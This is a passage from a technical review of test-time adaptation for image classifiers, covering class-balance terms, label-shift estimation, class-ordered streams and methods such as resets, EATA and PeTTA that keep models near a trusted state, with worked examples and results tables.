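The Frobenius norm, ‖A‖F, is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Maximising it encourages confident predictions, as minimising entropy does, and it reaches its maximum when every prediction is certain. The maximum squares loss is based on the square of this norm. Neither the norm nor the loss measures variety among the predicted classes.

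The rank of the matrix measures variety. It is the number of linearly independent rows, so when predictions are nearly certain, it roughly equals the number of different classes predicted. But rank changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so Cui and colleagues replace it with the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent patterns. The training loss is the negative of the nuclear norm divided by the batch size.

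When all the predictions are certain, the nuclear norm is simply the sum of the square roots of the class counts. The four photographs give these values:

| Predictions | Calculation | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| All undecided | √2 | 1.41 |
| Four "cat" | √4 | 2.00 |
| Three "cat", one "dog" | √3 + √1 | 2.73 |
| Two "cat", two "dog" | √2 + √2 | 2.83 |

The first photograph to move into an empty class raises the norm by 0.73, and the second raises it by only 0.10. The loss therefore does much more to stop a class from disappearing than to make the classes exactly equal in size. Like mutual information, it gives every even split the same score, whether or not the split is correct.

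Cui and colleagues compared the nuclear norm with two losses that reward only confidence. The last two rows come from a test with photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The network had labelled examples of 40 kinds, and its starting weights for the other ten came from relationships between their names.

| Test | Baseline | Entropy | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 76.1% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 87.1% |
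| Office-Home | 46.1% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 67.9% |
| Animals with labels | 77.2% | 87.5% | 87.7% | 88.3% |
| Animals without labels | 21.0% | 7.2% | 9.2% | 39.7% |

Entropy and the Frobenius norm gave almost the same results, so the gain from the nuclear norm probably comes from encouraging more variety in the predicted classes. The gain was largest for the animals without labels, which entropy minimisation tended to assign to the labelled classes. On CIFAR-100, where the classes are balanced and there is no distribution shift, the nuclear norm beat entropy by less than one point.

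On Office-Home, rewarding variety added 3.4 points over entropy minimisation in Cui and colleagues' tests, compared with 15.0 points for SHOT's balance term. They kept training on the labelled source images, whereas SHOT adapted without labels. The two systems also differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a balance term matters more when no labels are available during adaptation.

### Forcing equal assignment

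A balance term trades variety against confidence, so a model can still use some classes more than others. *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2019) instead requires each of the K classes to receive exactly N/K of the N images. The method alternates between training the network on the current labels and choosing new labels that fit the network's predictions as closely as this requirement allows.

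Choosing the labels is an optimal transport problem, the kind that asks for the cheapest way to move goods from suppliers to customers with fixed demands. Here, each image supplies one unit, each class demands N/K units, and assigning an image to a class costs minus the logarithm of its predicted probability. Solving this exactly would be too slow for millions of images, so they use the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which finds an approximate solution:

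1. Raise every predicted probability to a fixed power. Higher powers bring the result closer to the exact solution but take longer.
2. Multiply all the values for each class by a number that makes the class totals equal.
3. Multiply all the values for each image by a number that makes them sum to one.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until both conditions hold.

Suppose four photographs have "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so that ordinary pseudo-labels would all be "cat". With a power of one, the algorithm changes these probabilities to about 0.73, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.31, which add up to two. The last two photographs are then labelled "dog".

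With two classes, equal assignment amounts to subtracting the same number, here about 1.2, from every photograph's score. If a shared bias added 5 to every score, the algorithm would subtract 5 more and produce the same labels. Equal assignment therefore cancels the kind of drift that leads a model to give every photograph the same label. But it keeps the photographs in the same order, so if the dogs have higher "cat" scores than the cats, the labels will be evenly split but wrong.

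Asano and colleagues prove that, under the equal-size condition, minimising their loss is the same as maximising the mutual information between each image's label and its position in the dataset. They also rely on heavily distorted and cropped copies of the images, which favour groups that stay the same under these changes, as in IMSAT. They aimed to learn useful features rather than a particular set of classes, and trained several sets of labels at once because the same objects can be grouped equally well by colour, size, type or viewpoint. Having many equally good groupings is a problem for a classifier that must recover one particular set of classes, as Bridle and colleagues described.

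### Why small batches estimate the marginal badly

A batch gives a fair estimate of prediction entropy, but marginal entropy depends on the average prediction over the whole dataset. Bridle and colleagues therefore needed two passes through the data for each update, one to compute the average and one for the gradients. Later methods often use the average over a single batch, which works poorly when there are many classes.

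Suppose a model classifies photographs from 1,000 equally common classes perfectly and with full confidence. Its true marginal entropy is log 1,000, or 6.91. A random batch of 64 photographs contains about 62 different classes on average, so around 938 classes seem unused. A class with one photograph in the batch receives 1.6% of the batch's predictions, nearly 16 times its true share. Even though the model is working correctly, the marginal entropy of the batch averages only 4.12.

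The batch estimate is highest, at log 64 or 4.16, when the model assigns all 64 photographs to different classes. About 87% of batches of this size contain at least two photographs of the same class, and the balance term then favours assigning them to different classes. The estimate is also a poor measure of real bias. If the model predicted a class twice as often as it should, the expected number of those predictions per batch would rise from 0.064 to 0.128, and most batches would still contain none.

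Hu and colleagues prove that the entropy of the batch marginal is, on average, no higher than that of the true marginal. The average batch loss is therefore an upper bound on the true loss, so lowering the batch loss is still a reasonable aim. The bound is tight when the batch is much larger than the number of classes. With their batches of 250 and ten equally common classes, the average shortfall in marginal entropy for a perfect model is about 0.02, compared with 2.79 in the example with 1,000 classes.

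The nuclear norm has the same weakness. Cui and colleagues used batches of 36 images on the 65 classes of Office-Home, where the norm is highest when the model assigns all 36 images to different classes. If the classes were equally common, a batch would contain about 28 of them. They argue that the loss on labelled images penalises this false variety, but a model adapting without labels has no such loss.

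Equal assignment can avoid making labels depend on the batch by choosing them for the whole dataset at once, as Asano and colleagues did. *Representation Learning for Clustering via Building Consensus* (2021) describes a later variant by Caron and colleagues that solves the assignment separately for each batch. This suits data that arrive continuously, but the labels again depend on which images share a batch. A running average over many batches, as in DSBR, is a compromise, although it includes some predictions from earlier versions of the model.

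### Balanced answers unrelated to the task

Ding tested a balance term against the shared drift that makes self-rewarding models converge on one answer. The term adds β times the marginal entropy of each batch to the majority-vote objective. With two possible answers, an even split has the highest marginal entropy, so the term has no effect while the answers are balanced. If a small shared shift w moves every logit, the term pushes back with a strength of about 4β[p(1 − p)]²w. Majority voting amplifies the same shift by F′w, where F′ is the slope of its push. The shift therefore shrinks if:

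β > F′ / (4[p(1 − p)]²)

The threshold is highest when the model's prediction is evenly split. The slope F′ is then 1/8 and p(1 − p) is 1/4, which gives a threshold of one half. At a starting logit of 0.5, the threshold is 0.44. For entropy minimisation, the slope at an even split is 1/4 instead of 1/8, so the threshold is one, which equals the weight of marginal entropy in the firm-but-fair criterion.

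In simulations of the solvable model, no run with a weight of one half or more collapsed, even with 8,192 problems. Accuracy stayed at about 78%, the level expected if training only sharpened each problem's initial answer. A weight of 0.25 prevented collapse with 512 problems but not with 8,192.

Ding then tried the term on one of the small transformers that compare sums of digits, starting from an accuracy of 82%. Without the term, seven of eight runs ended up giving the same answer to nearly every problem. With a weight of 0.25, two of eight did. With weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, none of the 24 runs did, so the threshold from the simple model also held in a real network.

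Accuracy still fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. The networks gave both answers about equally often and with high confidence, following a rule that had little to do with the sums. Ding compared their answers with simple features of the input, and none matched them more than 58% of the time.

The balance term resists only changes that favour one answer overall. The network also had shared directions in which an update moves some problems towards "plus" and others towards "minus", leaving the average even. Ding measured the strength of these directions before the label-free training. The direction that moved all answers together had a strength of 14,500, and the three strongest others had strengths of 5,100, 2,500 and 2,300. On the same scale, a typical problem's effect on its own logit was 94. Once the balance term had suppressed the strongest direction, another could grow in its place.

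The result is a direct example of the 1991 warning, since these networks were both firm and fair but had learned an arbitrary split. It also shows that starting from a fairly accurate model doesn't always prevent this failure. On VisDA-C, SHOT improved from a much lower starting accuracy of 46.6%, perhaps because photographs of the same object tend to have similar features. In the digit task, changing one digit by one or two can reverse the correct answer, so the classes have no natural gap where a boundary could settle. Another possible reason for the difference is that SHOT froze its classifier. Ding suggests that a full remedy would have to suppress every shared direction that doesn't agree with the model's current predictions, but has not tested one.

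## What to do when the true classes are unequal

A balance term that favours equal use of all classes can damage a correct model if the true classes are unequal. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 photographs of cats and 10 of dogs, all with full confidence. Its prediction entropy is zero and its marginal entropy is −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1), so it scores 0.325 on the mutual-information criterion. Relabelling 40 of the cats as dogs would make the split even and raise the score to the maximum of 0.693, but it would lower accuracy from 100% to 60%.

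Training wouldn't make that change if the model were already fully certain, because the gradient would be zero. The damage starts with photographs the model is less certain about. If the average probability of "cat" is 90%, a photograph of a cat to which the model gives an 80% probability of "cat" pushes the model towards "dog" with a strength of 0.130. Under entropy minimisation alone, the same photograph would push it towards "cat" with a strength of 0.222.

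### Choosing a different target

Marginal entropy measures how close the average prediction p̄ is to equal proportions. Gomes and colleagues make this explicit by rewriting it as a divergence from the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the K classes a share of 1/K:

H(Y) = log K − KL(p̄ ‖ u), where KL(p̄ ‖ π) = Σₖ p̄(k) log[p̄(k)/π(k)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of proportions match and positive otherwise. Replacing u with any other target π gives a balance term for unequal classes. The table shows the resulting penalty for four confident classifiers of the 90 cats and 10 dogs.

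| Predictions | Accuracy | Penalty with equal target | Penalty with 90/10 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 0.368 | 0 |
| 40 cats labelled "dog" | 60% | 0 | 0.511 |
| Everything labelled "cat" | 90% | 0.693 | 0.105 |
| 10 cats labelled "dog", all dogs labelled "cat" | 80% | 0.368 | 0 |

The 90/10 target no longer penalises the correct model, but it gives much less protection against a model that labels everything "cat", because 100% cats is close to the 90% target. As with a 50/50 target, a model can also match the proportions while putting the wrong photographs in each class.

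The simplest source for the target class proportions is outside knowledge, such as past records of how common a disease is, but these records can go out of date. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* gives medical screening and fraud detection as examples of label shift, in which the class proportions change but the examples within each class look the same.

Sometimes only the general shape of the class proportions is known. Gomes and colleagues suggest a power law, with a few large classes and many small ones. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) found that many methods for learning features without labels implicitly favour groups of equal size. It also found that favouring a power law instead improved the features learned from unbalanced data.

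### Copying the proportions from labelled data

In semi-supervised learning, the labelled examples can supply the target. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, call their version distribution alignment. It corrects the pseudo-labels before the model trains on them:

1. Estimate the target proportions π from the labelled examples.
2. Keep a running average p̃ of the model's predictions on unlabelled examples over the last 128 batches.
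3. Multiply each predicted probability by π(k)/p̃(k), then rescale the results to sum to one.

If the labelled data are 90% cats and the model's average prediction is 95% "cat", the method multiplies each "cat" probability by 0.95 and each "dog" probability by 2. This mainly changes doubtful predictions. A photograph at 60% "cat" becomes 58% "dog", while one at 99% "cat" falls only to 98%.

The same rule does harm if the unlabelled photographs have different proportions from the labelled ones. If 40% of them are dogs and the model's average prediction is correct, the factors become 1.5 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog". A correct prediction of 80% "dog" then becomes 60% "cat". *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods for unbalanced data generally assumed the same proportions in both sets.

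Correcting for a change in class proportions that hasn't happened is also harmful. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) started from a model trained on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. Dividing the model's predictions by the training proportions, which removes its learned preference for common classes, helped when the new stream was balanced but hurt when the stream kept the original imbalance.

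### Estimating the proportions from predictions

Without labels or outside knowledge, a method may have to estimate the target from the model's own predictions, so a biased model produces a biased target. *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning* (Kim, Hur and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias on CIFAR-10 photographs in which the largest class had 150 times as many examples as the smallest. In the pseudo-labels from MixMatch, the predecessor of ReMixMatch, the ratio was 1,046 to 1.

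If the target is simply the model's current average prediction, the divergence is zero and the balance term does nothing. If it is a running average, it slows any change in the predicted proportions, whether the change is for better or worse. (AdaDEM's running average avoids this problem because it sets no target for class sizes.)

Kim and colleagues reduce the circularity by measuring the model's errors on labelled examples. Suppose a model labels 95% of cats and 40% of dogs "cat", and it makes 840 "cat" predictions on 1,000 new photographs. If c of them are cats, then:

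0.95c + 0.40(1,000 − c) = 840

The solution is 800 cats, fewer than the model predicted. With more classes, the calculation inverts a confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class for examples of each true class. Kim and colleagues build this matrix from ten held-out examples per class, then adjust the pseudo-labels to match the estimated class proportions, changing the confident ones least.

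The calculation assumes the error rates stay the same. If fog makes the model label 55% of dogs "cat", the same 800 cats and 200 dogs produce 870 "cat" predictions, and the old error rates give an estimate of 855 cats. The method is therefore best suited to pure label shift, but test-time adaptation usually also involves a change in appearance.

The other common approach is expectation-maximisation. It starts with a guess at the proportions, reweights the predictions to suit that guess, averages them to get a better guess, and repeats. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that this has outperformed confusion matrices when the model's confidence has first been corrected for bias. The paper's own estimator, LEIP, did better still on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. But a model's confidence is often unreliable when the appearance of the images changes, so these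 results may not carry over to corrupted images.

A method can also hedge by mixing an estimate with equal proportions. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes how ROID, a test-time method, does this with the average prediction p̂ for a batch:

smoothed share of class k = (p̂(k) + γ)/(1 + γK)

With two classes and γ = 0.1, an estimate of 90% and 10% becomes 83% and 17%. This limits the effect of a bad estimate, but it also moves a good one towards equal class proportions.

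*Keep It on a Leash* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating the unlabelled proportions. Its method, CPG, adds an unlabelled photograph to the training set only if the model gives the same confident answer for a lightly altered and a heavily altered copy. It then corrects for the class counts in this growing set, which are available at every step. The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with 100 times as many examples in the largest class as in the smallest. The unlabelled data had either the same proportions as the labelled data, the reverse or an arbitrary pattern.

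| Method | Same proportions | Reversed | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with all true labels | 85.9% | 86.8% | 87.0% |
| FixMatch | 68.4% | 57.6% | 62.2% |
| SimPro | 64.1% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| CPG | 76.9% | 82.4% | 82.1% |

FixMatch's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when the proportions were reversed, although the reversed data were no harder to learn from with true labels. SimPro estimates the unlabelled proportions from confident pseudo-labels, and Hou and colleagues argue that these estimates fail when the proportions are arbitrary. But SimPro's accuracy was about equally low in all three cases, so mismatch can't fully explain this.

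CPG's gain was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where it averaged 47.3% against 44.2% for FixMatch. Its class counts also include pseudo-labels, so they can misstate the true class sizes when its filter lets wrong labels through.

### Classes that arrive in runs

A stream can be balanced overall and still be unbalanced in every batch. For example, a car's camera records mostly other cars on a motorway and many more pedestrians in a town. Entropy minimisation can collapse on such streams, and a balance term that uses only the current batch would push the model to spread its predictions for a run of dog images over several classes.

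Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, adapt the model to a stored mixture of images instead of the latest batch. The memory holds 64 images with their predicted classes. Once it is full, the method handles each new image as follows:

1. If its predicted class is not the most common one in the memory, it replaces a random image from the most common class.
2. If its predicted class is the most common, or tied for most common, it may replace a random image of the same class. The probability is the number of images of that class in the memory divided by the number seen so far.
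3. After every 64 new images, the model takes one entropy-minimisation step on the whole memory.

If 200 cat images arrive and then 200 dog images, all correctly classified, the memory first fills with cats. The first 32 dogs each replace a cat, and the memory then stays evenly divided. NOTE also changes batch normalisation so that the network keeps its training statistics and corrects them only when a single image differs strongly from them. This requires replacing the normalisation layers before the original training.

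Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, leave the network unchanged and correct only its outputs. Their method, LAME, assumes that images with similar features usually belong to the same class. It starts from the model's probabilities q and repeats this update within each batch:

new zᵢ(k) ∝ qᵢ(k) · exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ(k))

Here zᵢ(k) is the corrected probability of class k for image i, and wᵢⱼ is the similarity between images i and j. Suppose the model gives a photograph a 45% probability of "dog", and similar photographs, whose weights sum to 1, average 90%. One update raises the photograph's probability to 65%. In a run of dog photographs, most of the similar photographs are also of dogs, so the update tends to correct mistakes. LAME has no balance term, and Boudiaf and colleagues call class-balance constraints irrelevant or even detrimental in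 this setting. Because the model's parameters stay fixed, errors in one batch can't affect the next.

Gong and colleagues compared both methods with Tent on severely corrupted photographs. The table gives error rates.

| Method | CIFAR-10, in runs | CIFAR-10, shuffled | ImageNet, sorted by class | ImageNet, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 42.3% | 42.3% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Tent | 76.4% | 18.8% | 96.9% | 76.0% |
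| LAME | 36.2% | 44.1% | 82.7% | 86.3% |
| NOTE | 21.1% | 20.1% | 80.6% | 70.3% |

NOTE did about as well on CIFAR-10 images in runs as on shuffled ones, but its class balancing contributed little. Its average error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in runs was 34.0% with the class-balanced memory and 34.3% with a memory that sampled past images at random. These streams were balanced overall, so a random sample of past images was already fairly balanced. With the new normalisation and no memory, the error was 39.5%, compared with 54.4% for the unadapted model.

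The pattern was similar on recordings of human movement from wearable sensors, where the same activity naturally continues for many samples in a row. NOTE cut the error from 62.6% to 51.0%, while Tent raised it to 64.1%. But NOTE balances its memory by predicted class, so if the model labels many dogs "cat", the "cat" half of the memory will contain dogs too.

In Boudiaf and colleagues' own tests, LAME raised accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on streams with runs, and by up to 15 points on one of them. It did not help on ordinary shuffled streams, where it was sometimes about half a point less accurate than no adaptation.

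More recent methods can be much less sensitive to the order of the data. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) tested six of them on vision transformers with low-precision weights, using streams that ranged from shuffled to almost sorted by class. None lost more than 1.4 points between the two extremes. The best, QuAR, scored 54.6% on shuffled photographs and 54.7% on nearly sorted ones, compared with 47.6% without adaptation.

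### How much a wrong target costs

Forcing equal class sizes can be worse than ignoring the unlabelled data. *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2022) tested methods that learn five new classes from a few labelled images and 75 unlabelled ones. Earlier benchmarks always had 15 unlabelled images per class, but Veilleux and colleagues drew the class proportions at random.

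With five labelled images per class, the accuracy of PT-MAP, which forces equal class sizes, fell by 18.2 points to 67.1% when the true classes were unequal. A simple classifier that ignored the unlabelled images scored 80.1%. TIM, which maximises mutual information, fell by only 4.1 points to 79.8%, but this required tuning the weight of its balance term on unbalanced tasks. With the original weight, it lost up to 20 points, and removing the term was even worse.

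They also proposed a balance term that tolerates more inequality while still penalising the constant answer. It replaces both entropies in the mutual information with a more general form:

H_α(p) = (1 − Σₖ pₖ^α)/(α − 1)

This becomes ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. At α = 2, the part that rewards confidence is the maximum squares loss, up to a constant factor. With α tuned, the method scored 82.5% on the same test.

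Another option is to give each class equal influence without requiring the classes to be equal in size. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) does this for separating an object from its background, where entropy minimisation can make the larger region absorb the smaller one.

*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) provides the most direct test of a wrong target during adaptation. Its method, SCALAR, stores recent predictions, usually 1,024, and rescales them towards a target with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm. Training gives equal weight to a loss on the rescaled predictions and the model's ordinary loss.

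They built streams of corrupted ImageNet photographs in which 50 of the 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images. The 50 common classes changed with each corruption in some streams and stayed the same in others. A third kind of stream contained only the common classes. The table compares error rates without SCALAR, with SCALAR targeting equal class proportions, and with SCALAR targeting the true proportions. The first three rows start from a method in which a slowly updated copy of the model supplies the pseudo-labels. The last three start from EATA without its penalty on parameter changes, and give the error in the fifth pass.

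| Stream and speed of adaptation | No target | Equal target | True proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common classes change, fast | 86.8% | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| Common classes change, medium | 48.3% | 42.9% | 42.5% |
| Common classes change, slow | 47.5% | 49.1% | 48.2% |
| Common classes stay the same | 78.6% | 48.7% | 43.3% |
| Only 50 classes present, slow | 44.2% | 48.7% | 42.6% |
| Only 50 classes present, fast | 76.9% | 52.9% | 37.3% |

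Where adaptation was unstable, the equal target prevented collapse and greatly reduced the error, even though the classes were unequal. Where adaptation was already stable, the equal target increased the error, by 4.5 points when 950 classes were absent. The error was 0.4 to 2.0 points higher with the equal target than with the true proportions when the common classes kept changing, and up to 15.6 points higher when the other classes never appeared. Giving the rescaled predictions only half the weight may have limited the damage.

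Each row averages only two or three runs, and some of the large errors come from a single collapse. A separate test with eight runs supports the stabilising effect. On a stream whose imbalance kept changing, fast adaptation with EATA collapsed four times. Adding SCALAR with an equal target prevented every collapse and reduced the average error from 77.0% to 57.0%.

In practice, it is hard to know which row of the table applies. Amar and Lindenbaum track the effective number of classes, which is e raised to the marginal entropy of recent predictions. A model that predicts 50 of 1,000 classes equally often has a value of 50, whether the other 950 are absent from the data or the model has stopped recognising them. They therefore also check the error rate, which requires labels.

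## Remedies that hold the model near a trusted state

Some methods keep entropy minimisation, or a similar form of self-training, but limit how far the model can move from its starting point. The assumption is that the original model, though imperfect, is safer than the model a long run might produce.

### Resetting at fixed intervals

The simplest of these methods regularly restores the model's original parameters, discarding everything it has learned from the new data. In *RDumb*, Press and colleagues adapt a model with ETA, which minimises entropy on selected examples, and reset the model after every 1,000 batches of 64 photographs.

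They chose this interval using four types of corruption that the main benchmarks leave out. They joined the four into one stream in every possible order, and repeated each stream until the model had seen 750,000 photographs.

| Batches between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 46.4% |

The exact reset interval matters little above 500 batches. Resetting every 125 batches is too early because ETA reaches its best accuracy after about 200 updates. Accuracy then declines slowly, so a model reset every 1,000 batches stays near its peak most of the time.

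The next table compares resets against ETA alone and against EATA, which is ETA plus a penalty on parameter changes. The network is a ResNet-50. The last three rows come from Continuously Changing Corruptions, the benchmark with 7.5 million photographs per run.

| Stream | Unadapted | ETA | EATA | ETA with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 corruptions in sequence | 18.0% | 43.8% | 41.8% | 46.5% |
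| 12 corruptions that take account of depth | 31.5% | 42.7% | 43.6% | 45.2% |
| Long run, easy | 34.1% | 41.4% | 48.2% | 49.3% |
| Long run, medium | 17.3% | 1.1% | 35.4% | 38.9% |
| Long run, hard | 1.5% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 9.6% |

Resetting did best on all five streams, although its lead over EATA on the easy and hard levels was about the size of the margins of error. Press and colleagues also tried nine networks on the medium level. Resetting beat EATA on seven of them by an average of 4.5 percentage points and lost on the other two by an average of 0.25 points. The largest difference was for ViT-B/16, which scored 50.2% with resets, 38.5% with EATA and 42.0% without adaptation.

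### What a reset gives up

Resets limit how long a failure lasts, but one can still develop before the next reset. On the hard level, a Swin transformer with resets scored 8.0%, below the 9.3% it scored without adaptation.

Resetting also discards useful learning. In Ma and colleagues' tests, ViT-B/16 adapted well to the snow corruption after seven other corruptions but failed when it started from the original model. A reset just before snow would have returned it to the worse starting point.

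The best reset interval can also differ between streams. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* tested resets on a stream of CIFAR-100 photographs that cycled through 15 corruptions 20 times. The average error was 36.6% with a reset every 1,000 photographs, 43.6% with one every 10,000 and 35.4% with one every 150,000. The longest interval matched the length of a full cycle, which the operator of a deployed model wouldn't normally know.

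### Penalising changes to important parameters

EATA applies a continuous pull towards the original model instead of an occasional jump back. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, add this penalty to the entropy loss:

β Σᵢ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ°)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ° is its original value, ωᵢ is its importance, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The importance is the parameter's Fisher information, which is large when small changes to the parameter strongly affect the model's predictions. EATA estimates it by averaging squared gradients over a small set of images like those in the original training data, with the model's own predictions as labels. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) notes that this calculation is needed only once, before adaptation.

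The penalty pulls each parameter back with a strength of 2βωᵢ times its distance from the start. If the entropy loss pushes steadily with strength g, the parameter settles at a distance of g/(2βωᵢ). A parameter with a hundredth of the importance ωᵢ can therefore move a hundred times as far. This suits the penalty's original purpose of stopping adapted models from getting worse on uncorrupted images, but it is less suited to preventing collapse, because parameters that matter little on those images may matter more on corrupted ones.

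Press and colleagues found no single penalty strength β that worked well in every setting. On the four corruptions they used for tuning, accuracy peaked at 47.1% with β = 100 and fell to 44.0% with β = 2,000. On the hard level of the long benchmark, accuracy was higher with β = 2,000 (8.7%) than with β = 100 (3.8%). A weak penalty allowed faster learning on the shorter stream but gave less protection on the longer one.

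Strengthening the penalty didn't help ViT-B/16 either. On the medium level, its accuracy fell from 38.5% to 27.8% and then 16.5% as β rose from 2,000 to 3,000 and 4,000. An ideal, infinitely strong penalty would have kept the model at its original 42.0%. Overshooting may explain the fall. Ignoring the entropy loss, each step with learning rate η multiplies a parameter's distance from its original value by 1 − 2ηβωᵢ. If ηβωᵢ is greater than one, the parameter jumps past that value and lands further away on the other side.

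These tests may understate what EATA can do. The official code estimates the importance from clean photographs, but Press and colleagues used the first 2,000 photographs of the corrupted stream because they considered clean ones unavailable to a model in use.

### A pull that grows as the model drifts

A fixed penalty has the same strength whether the model is adapting well or beginning to fail. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* introduces PeTTA, which adjusts the strength of the pull towards the trusted state during adaptation. PeTTA keeps two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student trains on the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights move slowly towards the student's. The user receives the teacher's predictions.

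PeTTA detects drift from the features. For each class, it compares the current average feature μ with the average μ₀ that the original model gave on images like its training data:

γ = 1 − exp(−d²), where d² = (μ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (μ − μ₀)

Dividing by the original variances in Σ₀ makes a shift count for more in a feature that used to vary little. PeTTA averages γ over the classes predicted in the current batch, then sets two numbers:

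λ = γλ₀ and α = (1 − γ)α₀

The student minimises its self-training loss plus λ times its distance from the original parameters. The new teacher is (1 − α) times the old teacher plus α times the student. The table uses the settings from most of the tests, λ₀ = 10 and α₀ = 0.001.

| Squared feature distance, d² | Drift, γ | Pull towards the start, λ | Teacher's update rate, α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00100 |
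| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.00090 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 6.3 | 0.00037 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.00005 |

PeTTA also has an anchor loss, −Σₖ p₀(k) log p(k), which penalises the student when its predictions p differ from the original model's predictions p₀ for the same image. It trains on images from a class-balanced memory similar to the one in NOTE.

The main test repeated a stream of 15 severe corruptions 20 times, with images from the same class often arriving together. For ImageNet, each visit to all 15 corruptions contained 75,000 photographs. The table gives error rates. PeTTA builds on RoTTA, and the reset method restores RoTTA's starting state after every visit.

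| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| EATA | 60.4% | 79.1% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| RoTTA | 68.3% | 68.4% | 96.6% | 99.6% | 87.9% |
| RoTTA with resets | 67.0% | 67.5% | 67.6% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| ROID | 62.7% | 62.5% | 62.6% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| PeTTA | 65.3% | 59.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 60.5% |

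EATA was the best of these methods on the first visit, but its penalty did not prevent collapse, and by the sixth visit it was worse than the unadapted model. Resets kept the error steady but prevented any improvement between visits, whereas PeTTA's error fell to 59.1% by the fourth visit. ROID came close to PeTTA here but failed on CIFAR-10, where its average error was 72.7%, compared with 22.8% for PeTTA.

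TRIBE, another adaptation method, beat PeTTA on CIFAR-10 with an average error of 17.5%, but its error rose sharply when the PeTTA experiments were extended from 20 visits to 40.

They also removed parts of PeTTA to see which ones mattered. The table gives average errors over 20 visits.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull or anchor loss | 42.6% | 63.0% | 93.4% |
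| Fixed pull, λ = λ₀ | 42.0% | 64.6% | 92.9% |
| Adjustable pull | 27.1% | 55.0% | 92.7% |
| Adjustable pull and update rate | 23.9% | 41.4% | 75.7% |
| Anchor loss only | 25.4% | 56.5% | 68.1% |
| Full PeTTA | 22.8% | 35.1% | 60.5% |

The fixed pull barely helped. On ImageNet, the anchor loss alone produced most of the improvement, which suggests that restricting the predictions protected the model better than restricting the parameters. On CIFAR-100, detecting drift and slowing the teacher mattered more. Weighting the parameters by importance, as EATA does, made little consistent difference when added to PeTTA.

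PeTTA also beat resets on the long benchmark, with an error of 64% against 75%, but those resets came every 1,000 photographs. Press and colleagues had chosen an interval of 1,000 batches, which is 64 times as long. Their reset method had an error of 61.1% on the medium level, where the unadapted model had about the same error as in PeTTA's test. The runs differed in other ways, so they don't establish which method is better, but the short interval probably accounts for much of PeTTA's lead.

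### Two unequal branches

ZeroSiam anchors the model to its own current predictions instead of the original parameters. Chen and colleagues split the end of the network into two branches, and process each batch as follows:

1. The earlier layers turn each image into a list of features.
2. The target branch passes these features directly to the classifier, which gives the prediction pʳ. This is the answer the user receives.
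3. The online branch first passes the features through one extra linear layer, the predictor, and then through the same classifier, which gives pᵒ.
4. Training adjusts the predictor and the normalisation layers to lower the loss, treating pʳ as a fixed target.

The loss adds a mismatch term to the entropy of the online branch:

L = H(pᵒ) + Σₖ (pᵒₖ − pʳₖ) log(pᵒₖ/pʳₖ)

The mismatch is zero when the branches agree and positive otherwise. Treating pʳ as fixed, known as stopping the gradient, prevents training from reducing the mismatch by directly moving the target towards the online prediction. The table gives the loss for one photograph at different probabilities of "cat".

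| Target branch | Online branch | Entropy | Mismatch | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| 70% | 82% | 0.471 | 0.080 | 0.552 |
| 70% | 99% | 0.056 | 1.087 | 1.143 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

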